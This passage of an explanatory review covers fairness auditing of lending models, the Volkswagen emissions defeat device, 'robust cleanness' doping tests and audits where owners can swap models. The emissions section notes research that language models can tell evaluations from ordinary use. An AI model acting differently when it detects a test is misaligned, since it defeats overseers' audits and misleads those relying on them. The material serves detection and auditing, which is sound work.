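Checking 40 groups can also produce false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the auditor should expect to flag two groups even when the model treats everybody alike. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) offers two ways to handle this, and the choice depends on what the auditor wants to claim.

To certify groups, the auditor needs bounds that hold for all of them at once. Cherian and Candès obtain these by resampling. They draw a new sample of the same size from the audit data, with replacement, recompute every group's disparity, and record the largest deviation from the original estimates after scaling for group size. After many repetitions, the 95th percentile of these deviations sets the margins for all the groups. As the sample grows, the probability that every bound holds approaches 95%. Small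 groups get wider margins. Below a size the auditor chooses, such as 1% of the data, halving a group's share quadruples its margin.

A weaker guarantee may be enough when an auditor is flagging groups for investigation. The auditor can limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are wrong. Cherian and Candès applied this method to COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending, using records of 6,781 people in 58 groups defined by race, sex and age. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above the average, and limited the false discovery rate to 10%. They accept the weaker guarantee because a false flag does less damage than a false certificate of fairness. That seems right for a regulator deciding where to investigate next, but a lender who has to answer each flag may disagree.

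### Too many groups to list

Forty groups are easy to enumerate. With 30 yes-or-no attributes there are already more than a billion combinations, and if attributes such as age and income are continuous, the number of possible groups has no limit. Nor can an auditor demand fairness for every conceivable group, because any imperfect model is unfair to the group of people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore fix a class of groups with a simple structure, for example those defined by a conjunction such as "Black and female and over 60". They call a model fair if, for every group $g$ in the class,

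$$P(g)\,\cdot\,\bigl|\,P(\text{approve}) - P(\text{approve} \mid g)\,\bigr| \le \gamma$$

Multiplying by the group's share $P(g)$ keeps the data requirement manageable. If $d$ binary attributes define the groups, a sample on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to estimate all $2^d$ quantities to within $\varepsilon$. But this weighting also gives small groups little protection. If $\gamma$ is 0.01, a group that makes up 1% of applicants passes no matter how the model treats it.

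The remaining obstacle is computation. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfairly treated group is equivalent to weak agnostic learning. Suppose each person has a label, 0 or 1, and there is a class of simple rules for predicting it. The class is weakly agnostically learnable if there is an efficient algorithm that finds, with high probability, a rule with an error rate of at most $\tfrac12-\varepsilon'$ whenever some rule in the class has an error rate of at most $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon'$ may be smaller than $\varepsilon$. "Agnostic" means the labels need not follow any rule in the class, and "weak" means beating a coin toss by a small margin is enough.

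Suppose the label to be predicted is the model's own decision, and the model approves half of all applicants but only 30% of a group that makes up a tenth of them. Then the rule "denied if in the group, approved otherwise" predicts the decision correctly for 54% of applicants. In general, if the group's share is $\alpha$ and its approval rate differs from 50% by $\beta$, the accuracy is $\tfrac12 + 2\alpha\beta$. Conversely, a rule that predicts the decisions better than chance identifies a group whose approval rate is unusual. An auditor who could always find unfair groups could therefore solve the learning problem.

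Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, for some populations no algorithm can efficiently (in polynomial time) audit a model for unfairness to subgroups, even when the subgroups are simple conjunctions, meaning groups defined by a combination of attributes. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) shows that the task stays hard even if the auditor only has to establish that a harmed group exists, without identifying it.

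This need not stop a lending auditor, because the theorem shows only that hard populations exist, and a bank's applicants may not be one of them. Lending law protects only a handful of characteristics, so if each takes a few values, a computer can check every combination. For larger classes of groups, auditors can use ordinary learning methods such as logistic regression, which often work well on problems that are hard in the worst case. The equivalence holds for each dataset separately, so a method that learns well on a bank's data will also audit well on it. Kearns and colleagues used simple regressions to search groups defined by weighted sums of 18 protected attributes in a dataset on crime in US communities, and found violations.

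A search that finds a badly treated group is stronger evidence than one that finds nothing. Anyone can verify such a group by counting, but when a search finds nothing, the group may not exist or the method may have missed it. *Distribution-Specific Auditing* makes a search that finds nothing more informative for some well-behaved populations. If the data pass a test for having the right shape and the search finds no significantly harmed group, the auditor can guarantee that the model is fair to the groups in the class.

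### Testing while the data arrive

So far the auditor has fixed the sample size in advance. An auditor who instead checks the results every week and stops at the first significant one will raise false alarms far more than 5% of the time. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test that allows this kind of checking.

The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that the model is unfair. At each step, one applicant from each group receives a decision, $\hat Y^0_t$ and $\hat Y^1_t$, and the auditor's wealth changes to

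$$K_t = K_{t-1}\,\bigl(1+\lambda_t\,(\hat Y^0_t-\hat Y^1_t)\bigr)$$

The stake $\lambda_t$ lies between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ and may depend only on earlier results. With a stake of 0.2, wealth grows by 20% when the model approves the first applicant and denies the second, shrinks by 20% in the opposite case, and stays the same when the decisions agree. If the approval rates are equal, no betting strategy makes money on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of wealth ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. An auditor who raises the alarm at 20 dollars therefore has at most a 5% chance of flagging a fair model, however often they check and whenever they stop.

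With approval rates of 60% and 50%, a constant stake of 0.2 would take roughly 300 pairs to reach 20 dollars. A real auditor needs more because they have to learn the right stake as they go. The expected number of pairs grows roughly with $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the true gap, so large violations are detected sooner. If the regulator tolerates a gap of $\varepsilon$, the number depends instead on the excess $\Delta-\varepsilon$, and the test needs more pairs near the threshold, as a fixed-sample test does. Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with a conventional test repeated on successive batches, using credit default data with a gap of about 3 points. The betting test stayed within its permitted rate of false alarms. The conventional test raised far too many unless it was corrected, and the corrected version was generally slower than the betting test.

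The betting test can show that a model's gap exceeds the tolerance, but if the gap is within the tolerance, the test just continues without confirming it. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* describes a test that can reach either verdict, and reports trials on models that predict income from US census data, with a tolerance of 5 points and at most 4,000 queries. For a model with a gap of 17 points, the audit reached the right verdict in all 20 runs, after 191 queries on average. For a model with a gap of 9 points, it took 2,349 queries on average, and 5 of the 20 runs ended without a verdict. In an audit of the gap among people with a good true outcome, which was 7.5 points, 16 of 20 runs were inconclusive. The stopping thresholds come from a simpler classical test and carry no exact guarantee about errors in this setting.

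### Choosing the queries

An auditor can also use fewer queries by choosing informative ones. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) did this for language models that classify text in *Audit Me If You Can*. Their method fits two small stand-in models to the answers received so far, one making the gap between groups as large as those answers allow and the other making it as small. The auditor then queries the inputs on which the two stand-ins disagree most, so each round of answers brings them closer together.

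The gap here is the difference between groups in how well the model ranks positive examples above negative ones. For a hate-speech classifier with a deliberately built-in bias, the average error in estimating this gap fell to 0.02 after 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for random sampling balanced across groups. The saving was moderate for GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model that had to infer people's occupations from short biographies: 340 queries compared with 1,748. With a looser target of 0.05, the audit of GPT-4.1-mini took 148 queries compared with 212, a saving that hardly justifies the extra computation.

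These figures measure progress against a true gap that the researchers knew. A working auditor would have only the interval between the two stand-ins, and Hartmann and colleagues warn that this interval is not guaranteed to contain the true gap when the stand-ins and the audited model have different architectures. The architectures will normally differ when the audited model is commercial. A random sample is slower but needs no stand-in.

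Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, prove a guarantee for honest owners. Each query contains one applicant from every group, and the auditor learns only how the decisions differ. Estimating the gaps between groups directly, to within an error of $\varepsilon$, takes a number of queries proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Their method needs at most about $1/\varepsilon$ times a measure of how complicated the possible patterns of differences are. For an error of 0.01, $1/\varepsilon^2$ is 10,000 and $1/\varepsilon$ is 100. But the auditor has to know what family of models the lender uses, and for a rich enough family the complexity measure is infinite and the advantage disappears.

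*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) combines active selection with betting. The auditor learns where the model seems to perform badly, samples more heavily there, and can still stop at any time without raising the rate of false alarms. In the paper's experiments, the method looks only for badly served groups that make up at least 5% of the population, so it would also miss the cell of 12 people.

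### A paired test on mortgage applications

Comparing each application with an altered copy of itself removes much of the noise. Suppose an auditor submits two versions of each of 500 applications, and the model denies 60 only in the first version and 10 only in the second. The gap is 10 points, as in the first example, but the margin of error is about 3 points instead of 6, because differences between applicants no longer contribute to it. McNemar's test, the usual one for such data, uses only the pairs in which the decision changed.

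Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, used this design on four open language models. They started from real home loan applications that US lenders had denied in 2023, all from neighbourhoods with a Black or Hispanic majority or an Asian share of at least 30%. For each one, they found a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income, and copied the application, changing only the neighbourhood's income relative to the area and the percentage of its residents who belong to a minority. This gave 8,373 pairs from five states. Testing both applications in each pair with four sets of instructions on all four models took 267,936 evaluations.

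Under the basic instructions, three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version clearly more often. The table shows the number of significant results among 15 combinations of state and group.

| Model | Average gap in denial rates | Combinations with more denials | Combinations with more reasons for denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 points | 15 | 14 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 points | 13 | 13 |
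| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 points | 11 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 points | 2 | 12 |

The largest gap, 20.6 points, appeared when Llama-3.1-8B assessed the 373 applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. It denied 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the copies. Group size also affected which gaps were statistically significant. Qwen2.5-7B's gap of 11 points for Black neighbourhoods in California was not significant because there were only 44 pairs, while its gap of less than 3 points for Hispanic neighbourhoods in Texas was significant, with 1,235 pairs.

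Mistral-7B's decisions hardly changed with the neighbourhood, but its reasons for denial did. The models had to give reasons for each denial from a standard list of nine codes, and Agarwal and colleagues compared the codes for pairs in which the model had denied both versions. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Mistral-7B gave an average of 3.5 reasons for the original and 2.6 for the copy. It used the code "Other" in 51% of the originals and 8% of the copies. Those percentages rest on fewer than 80 pairs, but "Other" was also significantly more common for minority neighbourhoods in 10 of the remaining 14 combinations. Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons, and an applicant can't correct or dispute "Other". An auditor who recorded only decisions would have missed the difference in reasons, however many pairs they tested.

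There is strong evidence that the neighbourhood fields affect the output of these four models. The researchers ran the models without randomness, so the same prompt always produced the same answer, and nothing else in the application changed. It is less clear how much the result shows about race. The prompt stated the minority percentage outright, so the test shows how the models respond to an explicit figure, which a lender could delete. It does not show whether they would infer race from a postcode or a surname. The neighbourhood's relative income also changed along with the minority percentage, and although the matching kept the income difference small, the design cannot fully separate the two effects. The prompts also lacked credit scores, savings and employment history, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood than they would with a complete file.

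The choice of models also limits the conclusions. They have 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and lenders are more likely to use larger or proprietary systems, whose gaps could be smaller or larger. Telling the models to be fair had mixed effects. An explicit instruction to ignore the neighbourhood cut Llama-3.1-8B's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but asking it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Agarwal and colleagues used a different prompt format from the one these models were trained on, which may have changed how much effect the instructions had. To get evidence about a particular lender, a regulator would have to run the same pairs through that lender's own system, for which black-box access is enough.

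## Emissions testing and behaviour that changes under test

A sample of loan decisions is evidence about a lender's model only if the model treats test applications the way it treats real ones. A similar assumption failed in the Volkswagen diesel scandal. For years, the company sold cars whose software recognised the official laboratory test and ran the emission controls properly only during the test.

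### One published cycle

In a laboratory emissions test, the car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that let the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a prescribed speed profile, called the test cycle, while instruments measure the exhaust. At the time of the scandal, the EU used the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which takes 1,180 seconds and covers about 11 km. The main US cycle takes 1,877 seconds and covers just under 18 km. Regulators publish the cycle and fix conditions such as laboratory temperature, so anyone with the equipment can repeat a test and compare results.

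The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 715/2007* (2007) requires manufacturers not only to pass emissions tests but also to limit emissions effectively "throughout the normal life of the vehicles under normal conditions of use". It also prohibits defeat devices, with a few exceptions. A defeat device is any element of design that senses speed, temperature or another parameter in order to adjust the emission controls, and that makes the controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect in normal use.

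A laboratory pass is good evidence of compliance with this duty only if cars that pollute on the road usually fail the test. Because the test uses a single published 20-minute cycle, a manufacturer can tune the engine so that the car passes however much it pollutes elsewhere. The EU's legislators knew of this problem. The preamble to the 2007 regulation says the cycle may need revising so that real-world emissions match those measured at approval, and it suggests considering portable measuring equipment.

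Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, according to *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017). Researchers at West Virginia University reported road measurements far above the US limit in 2014, and California's regulator was investigating by the end of that year. On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency formally accused the company, which later admitted using software that recognised the test. By then it had sold about a dozen affected models over at least six years. Technical documents for the engine control unit describe the recognition logic as early as May 2007, more than eight years before the accusation.

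Volkswagen had a commercial reason to turn down its emissions controls. Exhaust recirculation produces extra soot, which wears out the particulate filter. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint by New York's attorney general alleging that the filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the standard was 120,000.

### Reading 924 firmware images

Contag and colleagues wanted to know how widespread the recognition code was. They first reverse-engineered a few versions of the control software (firmware images) by hand. Bosch built the control unit and wrote its code, and carmakers adapted it to each model by setting constants. Bosch's documentation, which circulated among car tuners, describes each block of the software in diagrams and names its variables and constants.

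The researchers then built a tool to automate the search. It translated each firmware image from machine code into a form in which each variable is assigned a value in exactly one place, so that any result could be traced back to the inputs and constants behind it. The tool picked out calculations structured like a recognition step and compared their reference data with the official test cycles of several countries. For exhaust recirculation, it also checked whether the controller's settings depended on the outcome of that step. The tool analysed the firmware without running it, because the firmware would not easily run outside a car.

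The tool analysed 924 of 963 Volkswagen images and found the relevant code in 406. The code was active in 333 of them. In the other 73, the constants prevented the recognition step from ever succeeding, so a search for the code alone would have overcounted. The step could affect exhaust recirculation in at least 268 images, and it changed the settings in 247 of these. Analysing an image took less than two minutes on average, at least a hundred times faster than a dynamometer test. The images came from a tuners' collection and from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops, so the 44% with the relevant code is not an estimate of the share of cars that have it.

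The tool found only the kind of defeat device it was built to find. Contag and colleagues also searched by hand and found logic in the Fiat 500X that they consider a defeat device, although Fiat Chrysler had not acknowledged one. Because this logic worked differently, the automated search would have missed it.

### The same search on a neural network

Most of what made this discovery possible would disappear if a neural network controlled emissions. An analyst could isolate and study the firmware's recognition step because it was a separate block of code, but a network has only its weights. The firmware also held reference data that matched published cycles, while a network trained on a cycle keeps no readable copy of it.

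Tracing the flow of data would be less useful too. In the firmware, the trace could show that the recognition step affected recirculation in one image and not in another. In an ordinary network, nearly every input influences every output to some extent, so the trace would show connections almost everywhere. A network's internal values have no documented names, so researchers have to find out by experiment what each one responds to. Contag and colleagues could reuse a single search pattern on hundreds of firmware images, but a pattern that works on one network may fail on the next, because two networks trained from different starting values can behave alike with entirely different weights.

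Evidence of intent would also be weaker. Contag and colleagues chose their method partly because a manufacturer can hardly deny the purpose of code that checks for official test cycles. The owner of a network could reply that the behaviour emerged in training, which might be true. Evidence from language models suggests that this can happen. Needham, Edkins and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could distinguish evaluations from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that this ability had since become more common.

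A neural network is easy to run on its own, so an auditor with a copy could test it on millions of simulated drives, which Contag and colleagues could not do with the firmware. The auditor could also still read the network's list of inputs. A network that receives no temperature signal, for example, cannot react to temperature directly.

There is little public evidence that cars on sale use neural networks for this purpose. Kampmeier and colleagues trained a diesel controller whose final form was a look-up table, which an inspector can read. Learned models also suit predictive emissions monitoring, where software estimates a plant's emissions from operating data such as fuel flow and temperature, but there is little public evidence of how many regulated plants rely on them.

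### Robust cleanness

A tester who cannot read the controller's code can still compare a car's behaviour on the official test cycle with its behaviour on slightly different drives. Researchers in Saarbrücken and elsewhere have formalised this idea. They call software "doped" if it contains a hidden function that works against the interests of its users or of society, and "clean" otherwise.

*Is your software on dope?* (2017) explains why robust cleanness requires a program to behave properly on inputs near the standard ones, as well as on the standard inputs themselves. If only standard inputs counted, and the official test were the standard input for a diesel engine, a cheating controller would count as clean because it behaves properly during that test.

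The definition needs a contract that fixes the standard inputs, a way to measure the distance between two inputs and between two outputs, and a tolerance for each. For a car, the input $i_j$ is the speed in second $j$ of the official cycle, and the output $o$ is the nitrogen oxide emitted per kilometre. Let $i'$ be another drive and $o'$ its output. If the car always responds to the same drive in the same way, it is robustly clean when, at every time $k$,

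$$d_{\mathrm{In}}(i_j, i'_j) \le \kappa_i \ \text{ for all } j \le k \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d_{\mathrm{Out}}(o_k, o'_k) \le \kappa_o$$

While a drive stays within $\kappa_i$ of the official cycle, its emissions must stay within $\kappa_o$ of those on the official cycle. If the drive leaves that band even once, the requirement no longer applies for the rest of the drive.

Func-cleanness replaces the two fixed tolerances with a function $f$, and has no such cut-off:

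$$d_{\mathrm{Out}}(o_k, o'_k) \le f\bigl(d_{\mathrm{In}}(i_k, i'_k)\bigr)$$

The further an input is from the standard one, the more the output may differ, and whoever writes the contract has to choose how much.

Real cars don't emit exactly the same amount twice, so the full definition compares sets of possible outputs. Every output that is possible on the official cycle must have a close match on the nearby drive, and vice versa. A tester sees only one run at a time, so can never confirm the first condition. Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019) prove in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* that a clean car passes every test of this kind, but that a car that isn't clean may pass them all too.

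### Three drives in a Nissan van

Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns tried the definition on a Nissan NV200 Evalia, a diesel approved under the NEDC. They put it on a dynamometer and set the tolerances at 15 km/h for speed and 180 mg/km for nitrogen oxides. A human driver drove the NEDC and two variations. One raised the acceleration in part of the urban phase from 0.94 to 1.5 m/s². The other added a 5 km/h wave to the speed, with a period of about 13 seconds, so the target speed moved between 45 and 55 km/h where the official cycle holds a steady 50.

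| Drive | Largest deviation in speed | Carbon dioxide | Nitrogen oxides | Difference from NEDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEDC | | 189 g/km | 180 mg/km | |
| Stronger acceleration | under 15 km/h | 186 g/km | 204 mg/km | 24 mg/km |
| Added wave | under 14 km/h | 182 g/km | 584 mg/km | 404 mg/km |

Both variations stayed inside the speed band, so the contract allowed up to 360 mg/km of nitrogen oxides. The drive with stronger acceleration passed easily. The drive with the wave emitted more than three times the nitrogen oxides of the NEDC and violated the contract. Its carbon dioxide emissions, which rise and fall with fuel use, were slightly lower, so the engine did not burn more fuel.

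This result is a good reason to investigate the car, but it doesn't prove that the software is illegal. The car emitted 180 mg/km even on the NEDC, more than twice the EU's laboratory limit of 80. The researchers attributed this to missing calibration and the lack of the manufacturer's own preparations, so their set-up did not reproduce the approval test. Constant changes of speed may also be hard for a legitimate controller to handle. The researchers also chose the tolerances themselves. They argue that breaking a very generous contract is convincing evidence even if the manufacturer never agreed to it, and a tolerance that lets emissions double is generous.

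Human drivers' timing errors cause another difficulty. During the NEDC's acceleration of 0.94 m/s², speed rises by about 3.4 km/h every second, so a driver who follows the cycle perfectly but five seconds late is 17 km/h away from it. That is outside the band, and the definition no longer applies to anything the car emits afterwards. *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (Biewer, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2020) solves this by matching each moment of one drive with any moment of the other within a few seconds of it. In the paper's diesel tests, the revised definition flagged a case that the original had missed.

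### Searching for a violation

The 2019 experiment left open how to choose the drives. In their 2023 paper, Biewer and colleagues automated the choice. Their algorithm gives each drive a score, the tolerance minus the difference in emissions:

$$\kappa_o - |o_{\mathrm{NEDC}} - o'|$$

A negative score is a violation. The algorithm randomly changes the current drive, keeping it within 15 km/h of the NEDC. If the score falls, the algorithm continues from the new drive. If the score rises by $\Delta$, it still continues from the new drive with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta}$, where $\beta$ is a setting, because a search that accepted only improvements could get stuck. The algorithm stops when it finds a violation or has made 3,000 attempts.

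Running 3,000 attempts on a dynamometer would take almost 1,000 hours. The researchers instead recorded six road trips in two Audi A6 diesels, one registered in 2020 and its successor registered in 2021, and used the recordings to predict emissions. For any speed and acceleration, they predicted the average emissions across all recorded moments within 2 km/h and 2 m/s² of those values.

The 2020 car's predicted emissions on the NEDC were 86 mg/km, and a drive could exceed that by up to 88 mg/km. The search found a drive with predicted emissions of 182 mg/km, which is 8 mg/km over the allowed total and so scored −8. The 2021 car's predicted emissions were 9 mg/km, with 40 mg/km more allowed, and the worst drive found in 100 searches reached only 11 mg/km.

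Nobody had carried out either drive in a real car, and the violation was small, 182 against a permitted 174. The predictor is also crude. Its tolerance of 2 m/s² is more than twice the acceleration in the part of the NEDC that the 2019 test changed, so it barely distinguishes gentle from brisk driving.

A more basic problem is that the experiment could not catch a defeat device that recognises the laboratory test. The NEDC figure was itself predicted from recordings of road trips, which would contain only the car's road behaviour, so the comparison would miss the switch. The experiment does show that the search can find suspicious drives with little effort. To detect a change of behaviour under test, the tester would have to use a real laboratory measurement as the standard and then drive the suspicious cycle, as Biewer and colleagues propose to do next.

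### Flagging unfair scores

The same paper uses func-cleanness to check how software scores people. Each real applicant takes the place of the official cycle, and the nearby drives become invented applicants who resemble them. If $P$ is the scoring system, $a$ a real applicant and $s$ an invented one, the fairness score is

$$F(a,s) = f\bigl(d_{\mathrm{In}}(a,s)\bigr) - d_{\mathrm{Out}}\bigl(P(a),P(s)\bigr)$$

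Whenever the system scores an applicant, a monitor searches for the invented counterpart with the lowest $F$. If $F$ is negative, the two scores differ by more than the contract allows, and the monitor shows the counterpart to a human reviewer, who decides whether the difference is justified. The monitor flags applicants whose scores look too high or too low.

Biewer and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up system that scores job applicants between 0 and 1 from five marks. Two applicants who differ only in their skills mark, 0.20 against 0.19, score 0.53 and 0.50. The job needs a minimum of skill, so the researchers consider this small jump fair. In a modified version, applicants with skills marks of 0.20 and 0.13 score 0.67 and 0.49, a difference the researchers consider unfair.

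An older definition of individual fairness limits the difference in scores to a constant times the difference in inputs. The constant must be about 6.7 to permit the small jump between the first pair, but this also permits a gap of 0.21 between the second pair, so the unfair gap of 0.18 passes. The function $f$ can be stricter for larger differences in inputs. In the example, it allows a gap of 0.037 for the first pair and 0.126 for the second, so it accepts the first pair and flags the second.

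A lender could run such a monitor on its credit scores, but it would first have to choose a distance function that defines which applicants count as similar. If the function ignores postcode, the monitor will flag a model that scores two otherwise identical people very differently because of where they live, but the same model may pass if the function gives postcode a lot of weight. Choosing the function therefore involves the legal argument about proxies for race, and Biewer and colleagues offer no general method for making that choice.

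The monitor also does not check for gaps between groups, and a search that finds no counterpart doesn't prove that none exists. Biewer and colleagues have not tested it on real applicants, and they warn that reviewers might take a clean result as proof of fairness.

### Engine protection and motorway driving

Some controllers are designed to reduce emission control for good reasons. EU law allows such a device if it is needed to protect the engine against damage or accident and keep the car safe, or if it works only while the engine starts. *Manufacturers’ Type-Approval Obligations*, the UK's copy of the relevant chapter, lists these exceptions.

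Suppose a controller stops recirculating exhaust when the engine is close to overheating. On a drive close to the official cycle, this raises nitrogen oxide emissions from 80 to 300 mg/km. Under the tolerances from the Nissan test, that is a violation, even if the function is necessary and legal. The contract measured the distance between drives by speed alone, so a hot engine and a cool one count as the same input.

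A tester could add engine temperature to the distance. The hot drive would then lie outside the band and the contract would no longer flag it, but the contract would also stop flagging an unnecessary function that reacts to the same temperature. Robust cleanness can detect that behaviour changes, but whether the change is legal depends on the reason for it, which the manufacturer has to provide.

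According to a briefing by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2016), US rules require carmakers to disclose every auxiliary emission control device, meaning every function that adjusts the emission controls, whether or not they believe it to be a defeat device. This requirement suits software made of separate functions, but a neural network that handles the whole task has no such functions to list. Its maker could still explain which inputs it uses and why.

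The larger gap is that robust cleanness sets no limit on emissions once the car leaves the 15 km/h band around the official cycle. The NEDC starts with the car standing still, so a driver who heads straight for a motorway leaves the band within seconds. The car could then emit 1,000 mg/km for the next hour and still count as clean. Testers can add further standard cycles, each with its own band. Func-cleanness covers motorway driving, but engines under high load can legitimately emit more, so a realistic $f$ would have to allow higher emissions there.

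### Tests on public roads

The EU has since replaced the NEDC with a more realistic laboratory cycle and added Real Driving Emissions tests on public roads. The new laboratory cycle is still a single published scenario, but traffic, weather and route differ from one road test to the next, so a manufacturer can no longer pass by controlling emissions on one known speed profile. The road tests also work equally well for hand-written code and neural networks, because the instruments measure only the exhaust. The legal definition of a defeat device did not change with the tests, and *Light-Duty Vehicles*, guidance from the Dutch approval authority RDW, still gives the 2007 wording.

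Road limits are looser than the laboratory limit. In 2023, Biewer and colleagues gave the road limits for nitrogen oxides as 168 mg/km for cars registered up to 2020 and 120 mg/km for later ones, compared with 80 mg/km in the laboratory. A trip counts as valid only if its speeds and accelerations meet published conditions, so driving outside those conditions is not tested. Road-test results are also harder to interpret. If a car emits twice as much on one trip as on another, the cause could be a hill or a cold morning, whereas a laboratory tester can hold gradient and temperature constant and change only the speed.

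More trips would help, and Biewer and colleagues have used a phone app, LolaDrives, that makes informal road tests cheap. The app reads emissions data from the car's diagnostic port, but the car's own sensors and software produce that data, so a tester who suspects the manufacturer still needs independent instruments at the exhaust. Even then, the result applies only to the software installed in the car during the test.

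## Audits when the model owner can change the model

A lender can replace its loan classifier overnight without applicants noticing. Even an accurate audit then describes a model that is no longer in use. To assess the replacement from the answers already collected, the auditor has to work out what they imply about every model the lender might deploy next.

### The audit game

Yan and Zhang treat the problem as a game with three steps:

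1. The owner declares a family of models $\mathcal H$, such as linear classifiers, but keeps the particular model $h$ secret.
2. The auditor chooses an audit set $S$, records the model's decision on each case, and estimates the demographic parity gap.
3. The owner may deploy any other model from the family that makes the same decisions on $S$.

The owner has to preserve those decisions because the auditor can submit the same cases again later, and a different answer would reveal the change. The models still open to the owner form the version space:

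$$\mathcal H(h,S)=\{h'\in\mathcal H : h'(x)=h(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S\}$$

Let $\mu(h)$ be the gap with its sign, so that it runs from −1 to 1, and let $\hat\mu$ be the auditor's estimate. The estimate has fidelity if it is accurate for the audited model, and it is manipulation-proof if it is accurate for every model in the version space:

$$|\hat\mu-\mu(h)|\le\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad |\hat\mu-\mu(h')|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for all } h'\in\mathcal H(h,S)$$

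An auditor can meet the second condition only if the largest and smallest gaps in the version space differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. This difference is called the diameter.

If the family is simple, a few well-chosen queries can shrink the diameter to zero. Suppose a lender declares that it approves everyone whose income is above some cut-off, and 1,000 people with different incomes apply. The auditor asks about the applicant with the middle income, then about the middle of the half that still contains the cut-off, and so on. Ten answers locate the cut-off, and every model in the family that agrees with them treats all 1,000 applicants identically. After ten random queries, the lender could still move the cut-off within a wide range of incomes.

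For other families, the best next query is harder to find. Yan and Zhang define a strategy in which the auditor calculates, for each possible query, how many more would be needed after the least helpful answer, then picks the query with the lowest count. No deterministic strategy needs fewer queries in the worst case. But under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can closely approximate that count.

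The practical alternative is an algorithm that starts by guessing the owner's model. It looks for two models that agree with the guess on the inputs chosen so far but have very different gaps, then adds inputs that would rule out at least one of them. Once no such pair remains, the auditor submits the chosen inputs. If the answers contradict the guess, the algorithm makes a new one. In tests with logistic regression on two small datasets, it left a smaller diameter than random sampling at every budget tested, from 20 to 120 queries.

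### When the family can fit any decisions

Godinot and colleagues proved that clever querying stops helping if the family contains every possible way of approving and denying the applicants. In that case, for any audit set,

$$\text{diameter} = 2 - P(x\in S \mid A=1) - P(x\in S \mid A=0)$$

The two probabilities are the shares of each group that the auditor has checked. If the auditor has checked 10% of each group, the diameter is 1.8 out of a maximum of 2.

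All models in the version space agree on the audited applicants, so they can differ only on the rest. The proof compares two of these models. One approves every unaudited member of the first group and denies every unaudited member of the second, and the other does the reverse. No two models in the version space have gaps further apart. Subtracting one gap from the other cancels the audited decisions and leaves the unaudited share of the first group plus the unaudited share of the second.

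The result depends only on how many applicants the auditor queried from each group, not on which ones or what the answers were. A random sample therefore does exactly as well as any adaptive strategy that queries the same number from each group. The auditor can still decide how to split the queries between the groups. With groups of 300 and 700 people, each query reduces the diameter by 1/300 in the smaller group and 1/700 in the larger.

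An auditor who doesn't know the model family has to allow for every possible labelling, so the theorem applies to them too. An auditor therefore has to know the family to do better than random sampling, though knowing it may not be enough.

Real models can't fit every labelling of every possible applicant, but many large ones can fit arbitrary answers on a limited set of cases and still predict well elsewhere. Godinot and colleagues argue that their conclusion extends to these models. Their argument for this is weaker because it gives a lower bound on the diameter that depends only on group counts, and a lower bound doesn't rule out that some strategies do better than others.

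### Capacity in ordinary models

The capacity of a type of model is the number of different decision patterns it can fit. Suppose a model approves up to 50 listed applicants and denies everyone else. With two groups of 500 applicants, the gap between their approval rates cannot exceed 10 percentage points, and the auditor knows this before querying the model. If the list could hold all 1,000 applicants, the gap could be as large as 100 points.

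Godinot and colleagues measured capacity by giving a set of cases random labels and checking how well the best model in the family could fit them. In symbols, with $m$ cases, labels $\sigma_i$ drawn as +1 or −1 by coin toss, and decisions also written as ±1, the measure (Rademacher complexity) is

$$R = \frac1m\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Bigl[\max_{h\in\mathcal H}\sum_{i=1}^m \sigma_i h(x_i)\Bigr]$$

Scores range from 0, for a model family that can do no better than chance, to 1, for one that can fit any labels. The researchers tested linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees (which add up many small trees) with about 500 settings. The three datasets covered school results, reoffending and income. For each setting, they audited a random 10% of the data, then searched among the models that still agreed with the audit answers for those with the most extreme gaps.

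The diameter rose with capacity on all three datasets. On the school and income data, it came close to its maximum at the highest-capacity settings. The settings that predicted best on new data mostly had low capacity, and on the two larger datasets their diameter was near zero. An honest lender who tunes for accuracy may therefore end up with a model that is easy to audit.

An auditor can't rely on a lender's wish for accuracy to rule out the hardest-to-audit settings in a model family, because in most cases those settings reduce accuracy by less than 1% compared with the best ones. A regulator could instead limit the permitted settings, such as the depth of a decision tree. The declaration would have to be that specific, because "decision tree" covers both very simple models and models of almost unlimited complexity.

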